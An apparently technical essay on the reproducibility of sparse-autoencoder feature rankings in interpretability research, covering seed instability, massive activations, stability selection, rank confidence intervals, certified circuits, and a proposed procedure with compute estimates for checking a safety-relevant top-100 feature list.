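
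Most of the missing part was in features just below the activation cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features that were closest to becoming active recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. The second SAE therefore often had suitable directions but hadn't selected them. A feature that contributes to a behaviour in one seed may have counterparts in another that get an attribution score of zero on the same prompt because they narrowly missed being active.

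This doesn't necessarily change the top of a ranking. The cutoff was 6–15% of the largest encoder score on the same token, so features near it have small activations and usually small attribution scores. Li's measure covers connections of every size and doesn't show separately how well the largest ones carry over. Researchers could still reduce the problem with little extra work by recording the scores of inactive features near the cutoff when they compare graphs from two seeds.

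### Are top-ranked features safer than average?

Differences between retrained dictionaries may matter less for rankings. Stable features carry most of the information that SAEs need to reconstruct activations and preserve next-token predictions. A ranking selects influential features, so the top-ranked features should be more stable than the dictionary as a whole.

The evidence does not fully support the argument. Gerasimov and colleagues chose the features to mask at random, so their test could have missed a few influential unstable features, which a ranking would put first.

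The results on image models partly support the argument. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, features that passed in all four other seeds usually explained more of the variance in the activations than random sets of the same size. This was true of all five SAEs in the first setting and four of the five in the second. In the third, it was clearly true of only one, and in two others the features explained less of the variance than most random sets.

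In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested the argument much more directly, and it failed in seven of ten language models. They trained TopK SAEs from several seeds on each model and ranked the features by how much ablating each one worsened next-token prediction on Wikipedia text. They counted how many of the top 50 had a match in another run, using the usual decoder threshold of 0.7. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only 4–13% of the top 50 had a match, compared with 47–63% of all features.

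The table shows the share of features that have a match in another run, for six of the ten models. The last two columns are for SAEs trained after a correction, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Model | All features | Top 50 by ablation | Top 50 by gradient | Top 50 by ablation, corrected | Top 50 by gradient, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
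| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 17.0% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 45.5% | 93.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 16.0% | 94.5% | 46.5% |

The cause is a property of language models called massive activations. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few entries of their activation vectors. Attention heads attend to these tokens by default. In the activations Delisle and Tan studied, these values were so large that 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction.

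A TopK SAE can represent that direction in many ways. Suppose an activation is 10v, where v is the dominant direction, and let u be any direction at right angles to it. An SAE could learn v itself and give it an activation of 10. Or it could learn the two features

0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u

and give each an activation of 10. The u parts cancel, and the sum is again 10v. Another seed might use a different direction in place of u, at right angles to the first. The cosine between its features and these two would then be only 0.25, so none of them would match.

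Ablating one of the two features leaves 5v ± 8.7u, an activation with a large sideways component that the model never normally produces. The effect is large, so the feature ranks high, but this is misleading because the effect comes from upsetting a cancellation inside the SAE, and the direction u may mean nothing to the model. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 feature. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage.

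The L1 penalty in ReLU SAEs discourages such pairs, because the total activation is 20 for the pair and 10 for v alone. In the ReLU SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, 95–100% of the top 50 features had a match in every model they compared.

For TopK SAEs, the correction is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the top 50 had been less reproducible than average, this raised their match rate to 73–99.5%, well above the rate for all features. Researchers who don't want to retrain can instead exclude features that overlap with the dominant direction from the ranking. This removed at most 4% of the active features and worked about as well. The hopeful argument therefore seems to be right about ablation rankings that have been corrected for this artefact.

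Rankings by gradient, which safety researchers are more likely to use, look less reproducible. Gemma-2-9B had the most reproducible top 50 by ablation, at 92%, but only 16% of its top 50 by gradient had a match. The correction raised this to 46.5%, still below the rate for all features. Integrated gradients reached 88% after the correction. Researchers can't assume that one scoring method will give a stable list just because another did on the same model.

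The match rate also depended on the replacement value. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with other positive values it had taken, only on tokens where the feature was already active. Without any correction to the SAE, the match rate of the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 83%. Setting an activation to zero breaks the cancellation completely, whereas a typical positive value may break it only partly.

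All these SAEs were fairly small and were trained on only five million distinct activations, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if another dictionary contains a similar direction, but they don't report whether the matching feature also ranks in the top 50.

They report one test of whether matched features have the same effect. For each ranking, they chose five of the top 50 features and edited them to try to reverse a model's choice between "is" and "are", without letting an irrelevant noun affect it. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, editing features from the uncorrected rankings never worked. Editing features from rankings that left out the problem features worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 64–65% with or without the correction. Features matched across seeds gave the same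 success rates to within half a percentage point.

This agreement is encouraging for this behaviour, especially in Gemma-2-2B, where the features often succeeded. It is weaker evidence in GPT-2 and Qwen, because two sets of features that nearly always fail will agree anyway. The test also covers only features that have a match, so it can't show what happens to the rest of a list.

Safety rankings may be less affected by massive activations than Delisle and Tan's rankings were. Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the scores for a good answer from those for a bad one. Massive activations are much the same whatever the text says, so a feature that represents them should score similarly on both answers, and the subtraction should remove most of its score. Some SAEs also rescale activations before encoding them, which greatly reduces the dominance of a single direction. But no one seems to have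 checked whether either step is enough to make a safety ranking reproducible. A simple check is to compute the dominant direction and see whether any of the top features overlap with it.

### Are safety features especially unstable?

Safety features may also be less stable than average because they concern subjects that are rare in text, such as weapons and abuse. In GPT-2, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones.

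Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, describe safety as a "low-frequency concept domain". They trained SAEs with about 20,000 features on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and searched for features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. The number they found depended enormously on k, the number of features allowed to be active on each token:

| k | Safety-related features found |
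|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

Reconstruction kept improving up to k = 2,000, so a researcher who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would have picked the one with no recognisable safety features. Weng and colleagues think the number of safety features falls because a less sparse SAE spreads its features over frequent concepts and leaves few for rare ones.

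Their search method may explain some of the fall. They wrote pairs of queries with and without a concept, and kept a feature only if at least three-quarters of the queries that activated it contained the concept. With 2,000 features active on every token, a typical feature will be active on both queries in many pairs and fail this test, even if the SAE represents the concept. Either way, a list from the k = 2,000 SAE would have had no features with clear safety labels, so their absence would not have been evidence about the model.

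*Safe-SAIL* is weaker evidence on rarity. Weng and colleagues assume that safety concepts are rare in text but don't measure how often they occur. They trained the SAEs on queries and responses about the four subjects, where such concepts were presumably common. They also didn't retrain the SAEs from other seeds, so their counts don't show whether the same safety features would reappear.

Lim and colleagues found that rarity is a poor predictor of instability. A feature for threats or deception also has little in common with the word-fragment features that make up most of the unstable ones in GPT-2, so it could easily be both rare and stable.

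The evidence is more clearly limited for rare features. Delisle and Tan's ranking, like the masking test, uses average effects on ordinary text. A feature that matters only when someone asks for help with a weapon would seldom reach their top 50, so we can infer little about its stability from the stability of that list. To find out how stable such features are, researchers need to rank them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

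### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have ranked features by their attribution for a safety behaviour in several retrained SAEs and reported how much the lists overlap. The closest evidence concerns ordinary text or grammar, as in Delisle and Tan's work, or randomly chosen features in image models.

Ghosh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one test, they ablated the features associated with one class of text and checked whether this affected only that class. SAEs trained on five million activations gave nearly the same results as those trained on 500 million, even though very few individual features matched in one such comparison. So a procedure for choosing features can work about equally well in two dictionaries while choosing different features in each.

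In another test, which is closer to a safety intervention, Ghosh and colleagues suppressed the features associated with a subject to see whether the model lost its knowledge of that subject but kept the rest. The results varied substantially with the amount of data, the type of SAE and its sparsity, more than in any of their other tests. This suggests that even the combined effect of suppressing a list of features may depend on the dictionary. However, they didn't isolate the effect of the seed, so retraining an SAE with the same data and settings might change the results less.

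The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run for the "provocative" feature. A researcher could train a few more SAEs on the same model and rank each one's features with the original 35 pairs of answers and the original formula. Training would take most of the compute, because the formula needs only the saved activations, the gradients and the new decoder directions. The researcher could then check whether each new list has a counterpart of the "provocative" feature near the top, and whether steering with that counterpart increases misalignment by a similar amount. Repeating this for the other 99 features would show how much of the list reflects the model rather than one SAE training run.

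## Putting an error bound on the list

When repeated analyses give different lists, a researcher can count how often each feature appears and keep the ones that nearly always do. Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone ranked SAE features, mostly to pick out relevant genes or to rank schools and hospitals. Some of their methods provably limit the number of errors. But the limit covers only the kind of variation the researcher resampled, and "error" can mean something narrower than a safety argument needs.

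### Selecting from half the data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that works with almost any way of selecting items from data. For a feature ranking, it has five steps:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Rank all p features on this half and select the top q.
3. Repeat this, typically 100 times.
4. Calculate each feature's selection frequency, the share of the lists that include it.
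5. Keep every feature with a selection frequency of at least π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

With q = 100, the selection frequencies add up to 100, so the final list can contain at most 111 features at a threshold of π = 0.9, and it may be empty.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried this on data from 115 samples of a bacterium, covering the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes between samples, which removed any real connection between the shuffled genes and the vitamin. The ordinary lasso, tuned in the usual way, selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were unshuffled. When they also added some randomness to the lasso itself, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one.

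They also proved a limit on the expected number of irrelevant items in the final list:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed the procedure slightly. They split the data into two halves each time and use both, which makes it easy to see where the bound comes from. Suppose a feature has a chance θ of making the top q on a random half. The two halves share no prompts, so its chance of making both lists is θ². If it is on 90% of all the lists, it is missing from 10%, and those gaps can affect at most 20% of the splits. It must therefore be on both lists in at least 80% of the splits. Something that happens in a fraction θ² of splits on average can reach 80% with a probability of at most θ²/0.8. If all p features have the same chance, q/p, adding up their probabilities gives

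p × (q/p)² / 0.8 = q² / (0.8p)

For q = 100 and π = 0.9, the limit is 0.76 false selections for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.006 for one with two million.

The original proof assumes that the selection method is no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant items are equally likely to be selected. SAE features almost certainly violate the second assumption, because some are active on many tokens and others on almost none. Shah and Samworth need neither assumption, but they define errors differently. They count a selected feature as false if its chance of making the list on a random half is no more than q/p, the average over all features, regardless of whether the feature affects the model.

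### Why 0.006 is not very reassuring

With two million features, q/p is 1 in 20,000. The bound therefore applies only to features with at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of making one list, and it is unsurprising that these rarely make 90% of the lists. It doesn't cover most of the features that a researcher should worry about, because they have a much higher chance of making a list.

One such feature is harmless, but the attribution formula always overestimates its effect. It appears on every list, so it passes with a selection frequency of 100% and isn't counted as an error.

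Another problem is that the bound of 0.006 doesn't count borderline features. A feature whose true average score is exactly at the cutoff makes the list for half of all possible datasets. But the half-samples all come from the same dataset, so if the feature's average happens to be above the cutoff in that dataset, it will be above the cutoff in most of the halves too. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the feature's selection frequency is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it has a 10% chance of passing a threshold of 0.9. With 80 features this close to the cutoff, about eight would end up on the "stable" list.

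Shah and Samworth's theorem also lets us use a stricter definition of an error, which counts every feature that makes the list on at most half of the half-samples. The 80 borderline features fill about 40 places on each list, so the bound becomes 0.5/0.8 × 40 = 25 false selections. If the share of splits in which a feature makes both lists has a distribution with a single peak, the bound for 50 splits falls to about nine. Both bounds are much higher than 0.006, but they are also much more informative.

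A large dictionary can also make the bound look better than it is. Adding a million dead features would lower the bound without changing the list. If only 400 features are active on the prompts, it makes more sense to set p = 400, and the bound for q = 100 rises from 0.76 to 31. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2018) recommends deciding how many errors are tolerable, choosing π, and then solving for q. With π = 0.9 and one tolerable error, q can be 114 for 16,384 candidates but only 17 for 400.

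Halving the data causes a further difficulty when the dataset is small. OpenAI's smaller case study has 35 answer pairs, so the selection frequencies would describe lists based on only 17. In the earlier example of two features competing for the last place, using 17 pairs instead of 35 raises the chance of choosing the wrong one from 33% to 38%.

Shah and Samworth's bound on omissions is more useful for arguments about what is *missing* from a list. Suppose 60 features each make the list on 95% of half-samples, so that a single list leaves out three of them on average. If the researcher accepts a longer list and keeps every feature that appears on at least 10% of the lists, the expected number of omissions from these 60 is at most 0.05/0.8 × 3, or about 0.2.

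### Why the bootstrap fails near ties

To show how far a feature might move in the ranking, a researcher needs a confidence interval for its rank, such as "between 3rd and 40th", which a selection frequency doesn't provide. One way to estimate the interval is to bootstrap the prompts, recompute the ranking 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of each feature's ranks. Hall and Miller (2009) showed in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that this method is unreliable when features have nearly equal true scores.

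Suppose two features are exactly tied. On a new dataset, each has a 50% chance of ranking higher. In our dataset, the first leads by one standard error, by luck. The bootstrap samples scatter around this lead, so the first feature ranks higher in 84% of them. More prompts don't help, because the typical lead due to luck shrinks at the same rate as the standard error.

The distortion grows with the number of features. Hall and Miller give an example with five tied items, one of which happens to score one standard error too high. The bootstrap gives that item an average rank of 1.95, although its average rank on new data would be 3. The bootstrap also understates how much the rank varies. If 50 features were tied, the one that happened to score highest would typically have an average bootstrap rank between 5th and 6th, compared with 25.5 on new data.

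*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that bootstrap intervals for ranks can miss their stated confidence level when there are more than two items. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) reports the same problem for intervals meant to cover all the ranks at once, and advises against using the bootstrap for ranks.

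Hall and Miller fix this by drawing fewer prompts in each bootstrap sample than the dataset contains. Smaller samples are noisier, so a lucky lead matters less. With 30% as many prompts, the lead of one standard error remains in 71% of samples instead of 84%. They applied this method to a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that were more than 14 places wide on average. With samples about a third of the full size, the intervals were 58% wider, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

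The researcher still has to choose the sample size, and the method works only if the true gaps are either clearly large or close to zero. Another method smooths the ranks, so that a feature's rank changes gradually, instead of by a whole place, when it passes a feature with a nearly equal value. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) explains that near-ties also require wider intervals. Mogstad and colleagues object that this approach depends on delicate tuning.

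### Comparing features in pairs

Mogstad and colleagues avoid bootstrapping the ranks by comparing the scores in pairs. They illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by how much upward mobility children from poor families have:

| Area | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
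| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Trenton scores significantly lower than Linton and significantly higher than Albany, but the data can't separate it from Gordon or Jordan. One area must rank above it and one below, so its rank is between 2 and 4. In general, with p items,

best possible rank = 1 + (number of items that score significantly higher)

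worst possible rank = p − (number of items that score significantly lower)

The confidence intervals for the differences must all be correct at once with 95% probability, so they are wider than ordinary intervals. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds the right width by simulating the largest error over all pairs. Simulation works for differences between averages because they change smoothly, unlike ranks, which jump.

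The same comparisons give a confidence set for the top k. This set contains every item that the data can't rule out of the top k and, with at least 95% probability, all of the true top k. It usually has more than k members. In the example, four areas could be among the top two.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, adapted the approach to importance scores for a model's inputs. They compare each pair of inputs on the same examples, so that noise common to both cancels, and then correct for the number of comparisons. In simulations, their intervals were meant to cover all the true ranks 90% of the time but did so almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. The ordinary bootstrap did so less than 90% of the time in some conditions. On a dataset with 118 inputs, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, and each of these had an interval 31 places wide. Neuhof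 and Benjamini recommend filtering out such inputs first.

Filtering alone wouldn't make this work for a small safety dataset. Suppose 400 SAE features remain, their scores are independent, and each score's standard deviation equals its mean. With 1,000 pairs of answers and Neuhof and Benjamini's correction, the test could separate a feature only from those scoring less than about 80% as much. With the 148 pairs in OpenAI's larger case study, it could separate the feature only from those scoring less than about half as much. With 35 pairs, the test would narrowly fail to separate the feature from one that scored zero, and the confidence set for the top 100 would contain all 400. The results would be better if scores rose and fell together across prompts.

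If the data can't determine the ranking, the method should give wide intervals. Mogstad and colleagues found that international rankings of school systems and mobility rankings of the 50 most populous areas held up fairly well, but when they ranked every county, the intervals became largely uninformative. They also re-examined an experiment in Seattle that helped poor families move to "high-mobility" neighbourhoods, defined as the top third by estimated mobility. These neighbourhoods didn't have significantly higher mobility than the rest, so the families may not have moved to places with better mobility.

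### When similar features split the vote

Stability selection can also reject a real cause because two features represent it. Suppose a model has two features for threats, each active on a different half of the prompts. Each scores 2 when active and 0 otherwise, and a feature needs an average score of 1 to make the list. In any half-sample of 17 prompts, one feature is active on at least nine and makes the list, while the other is active on at most eight and doesn't. Each has a selection frequency of about 50%, so neither passes a 90% threshold, even though every list includes one of them.

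Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention a simple remedy, counting how often *at least one* member of a group makes the list, which here would be 100% of the time. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a tool for studying DNA sequences, does something similar. It merges different measures of the same property into one concept, tests whether that concept is stable across half-samples, and separately measures how much accuracy the model loses without it.

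Grouping requires someone to decide which features belong together. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) avoids that decision by comparing the subspaces that the selected features span. Its example uses genes associated with breast cancer outcomes. Two of them, H3F3A and EIF5B, have activity levels with a correlation of 0.974, so one might be selected in half of the subsamples and the other in the rest. Ordinary stability selection would then give each gene a score of 0.5.

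The subspace method asks how much of a gene's variation the selected genes can reproduce. For two sets of genes, the measure of similarity is

trace(P₁P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. For single genes, this is the squared correlation, which is 0.95 for this pair. H3F3A therefore gets a score of 1 when a subsample selects it and at least 0.95 when a subsample selects EIF5B, for an average of at least 0.97.

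The method then searches for *sets* of genes that are stable together. It can return several alternative sets, because a list with both H3F3A and EIF5B would be redundant. On artificial data with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection selected no variables and had a prediction error of 17.38. A version that groups similar variables in advance selected eight and had an error of 9.20. The subspace method selected 12 and had an error of 0.32.

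These results are for linear regression, and researchers would have to adapt the method to SAE features. If they compared decoder directions, unrelated features would count as partial matches, because subspaces overlap by chance. Comparing what the features contribute on each token would probably be better. Features that predict each other well can still have different effects when ablated, so researchers would also need to run a causal test on any stable group.

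### Voting over pruning thresholds

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applied the idea of selection frequencies to attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh varied two thresholds that determine how many features and connections remain after pruning, instead of resampling the data. The method computes one graph per prompt and prunes it in several ways. The connections that survive every pruning are called the core. Pruning and voting added only 5.5% to the running time.

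In one analysis with three settings, the core was 625 connections, or 2.5% of all those that survived at least once. Another 73% survived under only one setting. But the three settings were nested, meaning that each stricter graph was contained in the looser ones, so the core was just the strictest graph. The 2.5% therefore measures how much smaller the strictest graph was than the loosest, and isn't evidence of severe instability.

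Parekh recognised this problem and also tried nine settings that weren't nested. For example, one kept few features but many of their connections, while another did the opposite. Pairs of these graphs had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama, so two graphs of equal size would share about half their connections. The prompt, scores and features were the same each time, so the differences came only from the choice of thresholds.

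Stability only weakly predicted causal importance. In the analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between a connection's selection frequency and its approximate ablation effect was 0.29. The correlation was low partly because three settings allow only three selection frequencies, and most connections had the lowest. If it was calculated over all the connections, these ties would have limited it to about 0.77 at most, which is still far above 0.29.

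The core as a whole did better. Parekh replaced the activations of the core's features with those from a prompt with a different answer, which moved the model's output towards that answer. The shift was 57% as large as when he replaced every feature that survived under any setting, compared with 20% for the same number of random features. This test appears to use the nested settings too, so it is evidence for the strictest graph and not for the voting.

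CIRCUS has no equivalent of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's error bound, as Parekh points out, because the researcher picks the settings instead of drawing them at random. A connection that appears under all nine settings could still be missing under a tenth.

### Guarantees against changes to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) vary the data and prove a guarantee about circuits. Their procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs an ordinary circuit search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the runs give high confidence that the search would select that component in more than a share τ of such subsets. It excludes a component if the runs give high confidence that the search would leave it out in more than a share τ. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the component stays out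 of the circuit.

The guarantee concerns any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If d is the deletion probability, then

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

To see why, suppose someone replaces r examples. The procedure deletes all of them with probability dʳ, in which case the edit makes no difference. The edit can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − dʳ. With d = 0.99 and r = 50, this bound is 0.395, so a component that starts with a share above 0.90 will still have a majority.

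The proof establishes only that the majority stays the same, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that the method's decision stays the same. A component's share could fall from 90% to 51%, and someone who ran the whole procedure on the edited dataset would then leave that component out.

In GPT-2 small, certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, but the certified ones were smaller:

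| Task | Connections in ordinary circuit | Connections in certified circuit | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
| Right name, longer prompts | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Next year | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |

Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per task. To get a guarantee as strong as 42 or 50 edits, they had to delete each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per subset. About 37% of the subsets would contain no prompts, so the votes depend heavily on what the search returns when it has no data. They also tuned the settings for each task and reported the best result, which favours the certified circuits.

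Small subsets favour components that matter on almost every prompt. If half the prompts use one template and half use another, a component that matters for only one template will get about half the votes, and the method will abstain. That may be desirable when looking for what all examples of a concept share, but it would be dangerous when looking for a feature that causes harm only after an unusual request.

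For image models, the guarantee covered just one edit to a set of 50 images. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits identified 94% of objects correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. However, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The 94% therefore doesn't show that the circuits recognise objects better than the full model does.

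Their most useful result for feature rankings may be the running time. On an image model, the 1,000 repetitions took only 2.4 times as long as a single run, because the researchers saved each image's scores and reused them. An attribution ranking is also an average of scores for individual prompts, so anyone who saves those scores can resample them with little extra computation.

### A procedure for a top-100 list

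The three main sources of instability can interact. For example, Delisle and Tan found that nearly all of one model's top features had a match in a retrained dictionary under one scoring method, but few did under another. Changing the prompts, the formula and the dictionary one at a time would miss such effects, so a researcher should test them in combination. One way to do this is as follows:

1. **Fix the rules.** Before looking at any ranking, choose the output to measure, the way to average over tokens, the cutoff and the thresholds for calling a feature stable. Collect 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers with several prompt templates, and set aside 200 more pairs for testing.
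2. **Retrain the dictionary.** Train five more SAEs with new seeds and otherwise identical settings.
3. **Score every feature in all six dictionaries.** Use a single gradient with a zero baseline, a single gradient with an average baseline, and integrated gradients with an average baseline. Save the scores for each pair of answers.
4. **Resample the prompts.** Split the 1,000 pairs in half 50 times and make a top 100 from each half. With three formulas and six dictionaries, this gives 1,800 lists. Then repeat the ranking with one template left out at a time.
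5. **Match and group the features.** Find each listed feature's counterparts in the other dictionaries, and group near-duplicates so that they don't split the vote.
6. **Test the effects.** Ablate about 1,000 candidates one at a time on the 200 unused pairs. Then suppress each dictionary's whole list and measure how often the model still misbehaves.

The table gives rough compute requirements for a model with eight billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations. It assumes that each SAE has 131,072 features and trains on a billion tokens, that each prompt and its answer total 300 tokens, and that a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

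| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations once for all five new SAEs | 11 |
| Training the five SAEs | 22 |
| Scoring with single gradients | 0.02 |
| Scoring with integrated gradients, ten points | 1.2 |
| Making 1,800 lists from about 9 gigabytes of saved scores | No model runs |
| Ablating 1,000 features separately | 1.3 |
| Suppressing whole lists and sampling new answers | Under 1 |

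Training the SAEs and collecting their data account for about 90% of the total. With two million features, training would take about 340 hours instead of 22.

The researcher should report the results separately for each formula and dictionary, because an average would hide the reason for any instability. Four invented features show how to read them:

| Feature | Selection frequency in the original dictionary (zero baseline, average baseline, integrated gradients) | New dictionaries with a stable counterpart | Interpretation |
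|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 98%, 97% | 5 of 5 | Stable under all three changes |
| B | 99%, 14%, 11% | 5 of 5, with a zero baseline only | Depends on the baseline |
| C | 100%, 99%, 98% | 1 of 5 | May be specific to one SAE |
| D | 56%, 51%, 49% | 0 of 5 | Close to the cutoff, so more prompts might help |

Méloux and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.8 for the average overlap between whole lists, so a list could meet it and still include features like D.

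The error bound for stability selection applies only within one combination of formula and dictionary. No bound can cover the choice of formula, because nobody draws formulas at random. Seeds are random, but five is a small sample. If a researcher picks one feature in advance and finds a stable counterpart in all five new dictionaries, they can conclude with 95% confidence that more than 55% of retrained dictionaries would contain one, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Raising that figure to 90% would take stable counterparts in 29 out of 29 dictionaries. For a joint claim about all 100 features, with five successes each, the bound for each feature drops to 22%.

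Features that pass every test form a short list of well-supported candidates. The researcher also needs a longer list to look for worrying features that a single analysis might miss. It contains every feature that reaches the top 100 in at least 10% of half-samples under any formula in any dictionary, including features that only one SAE learned, which a pooled dictionary would drop.

A researcher who doesn't have the resources to retrain the SAE can do the rest in about an hour of GPU time, since they have only one dictionary to score and fewer candidates to ablate. The resulting list may be stable across prompts and formulas but could still be specific to that dictionary.
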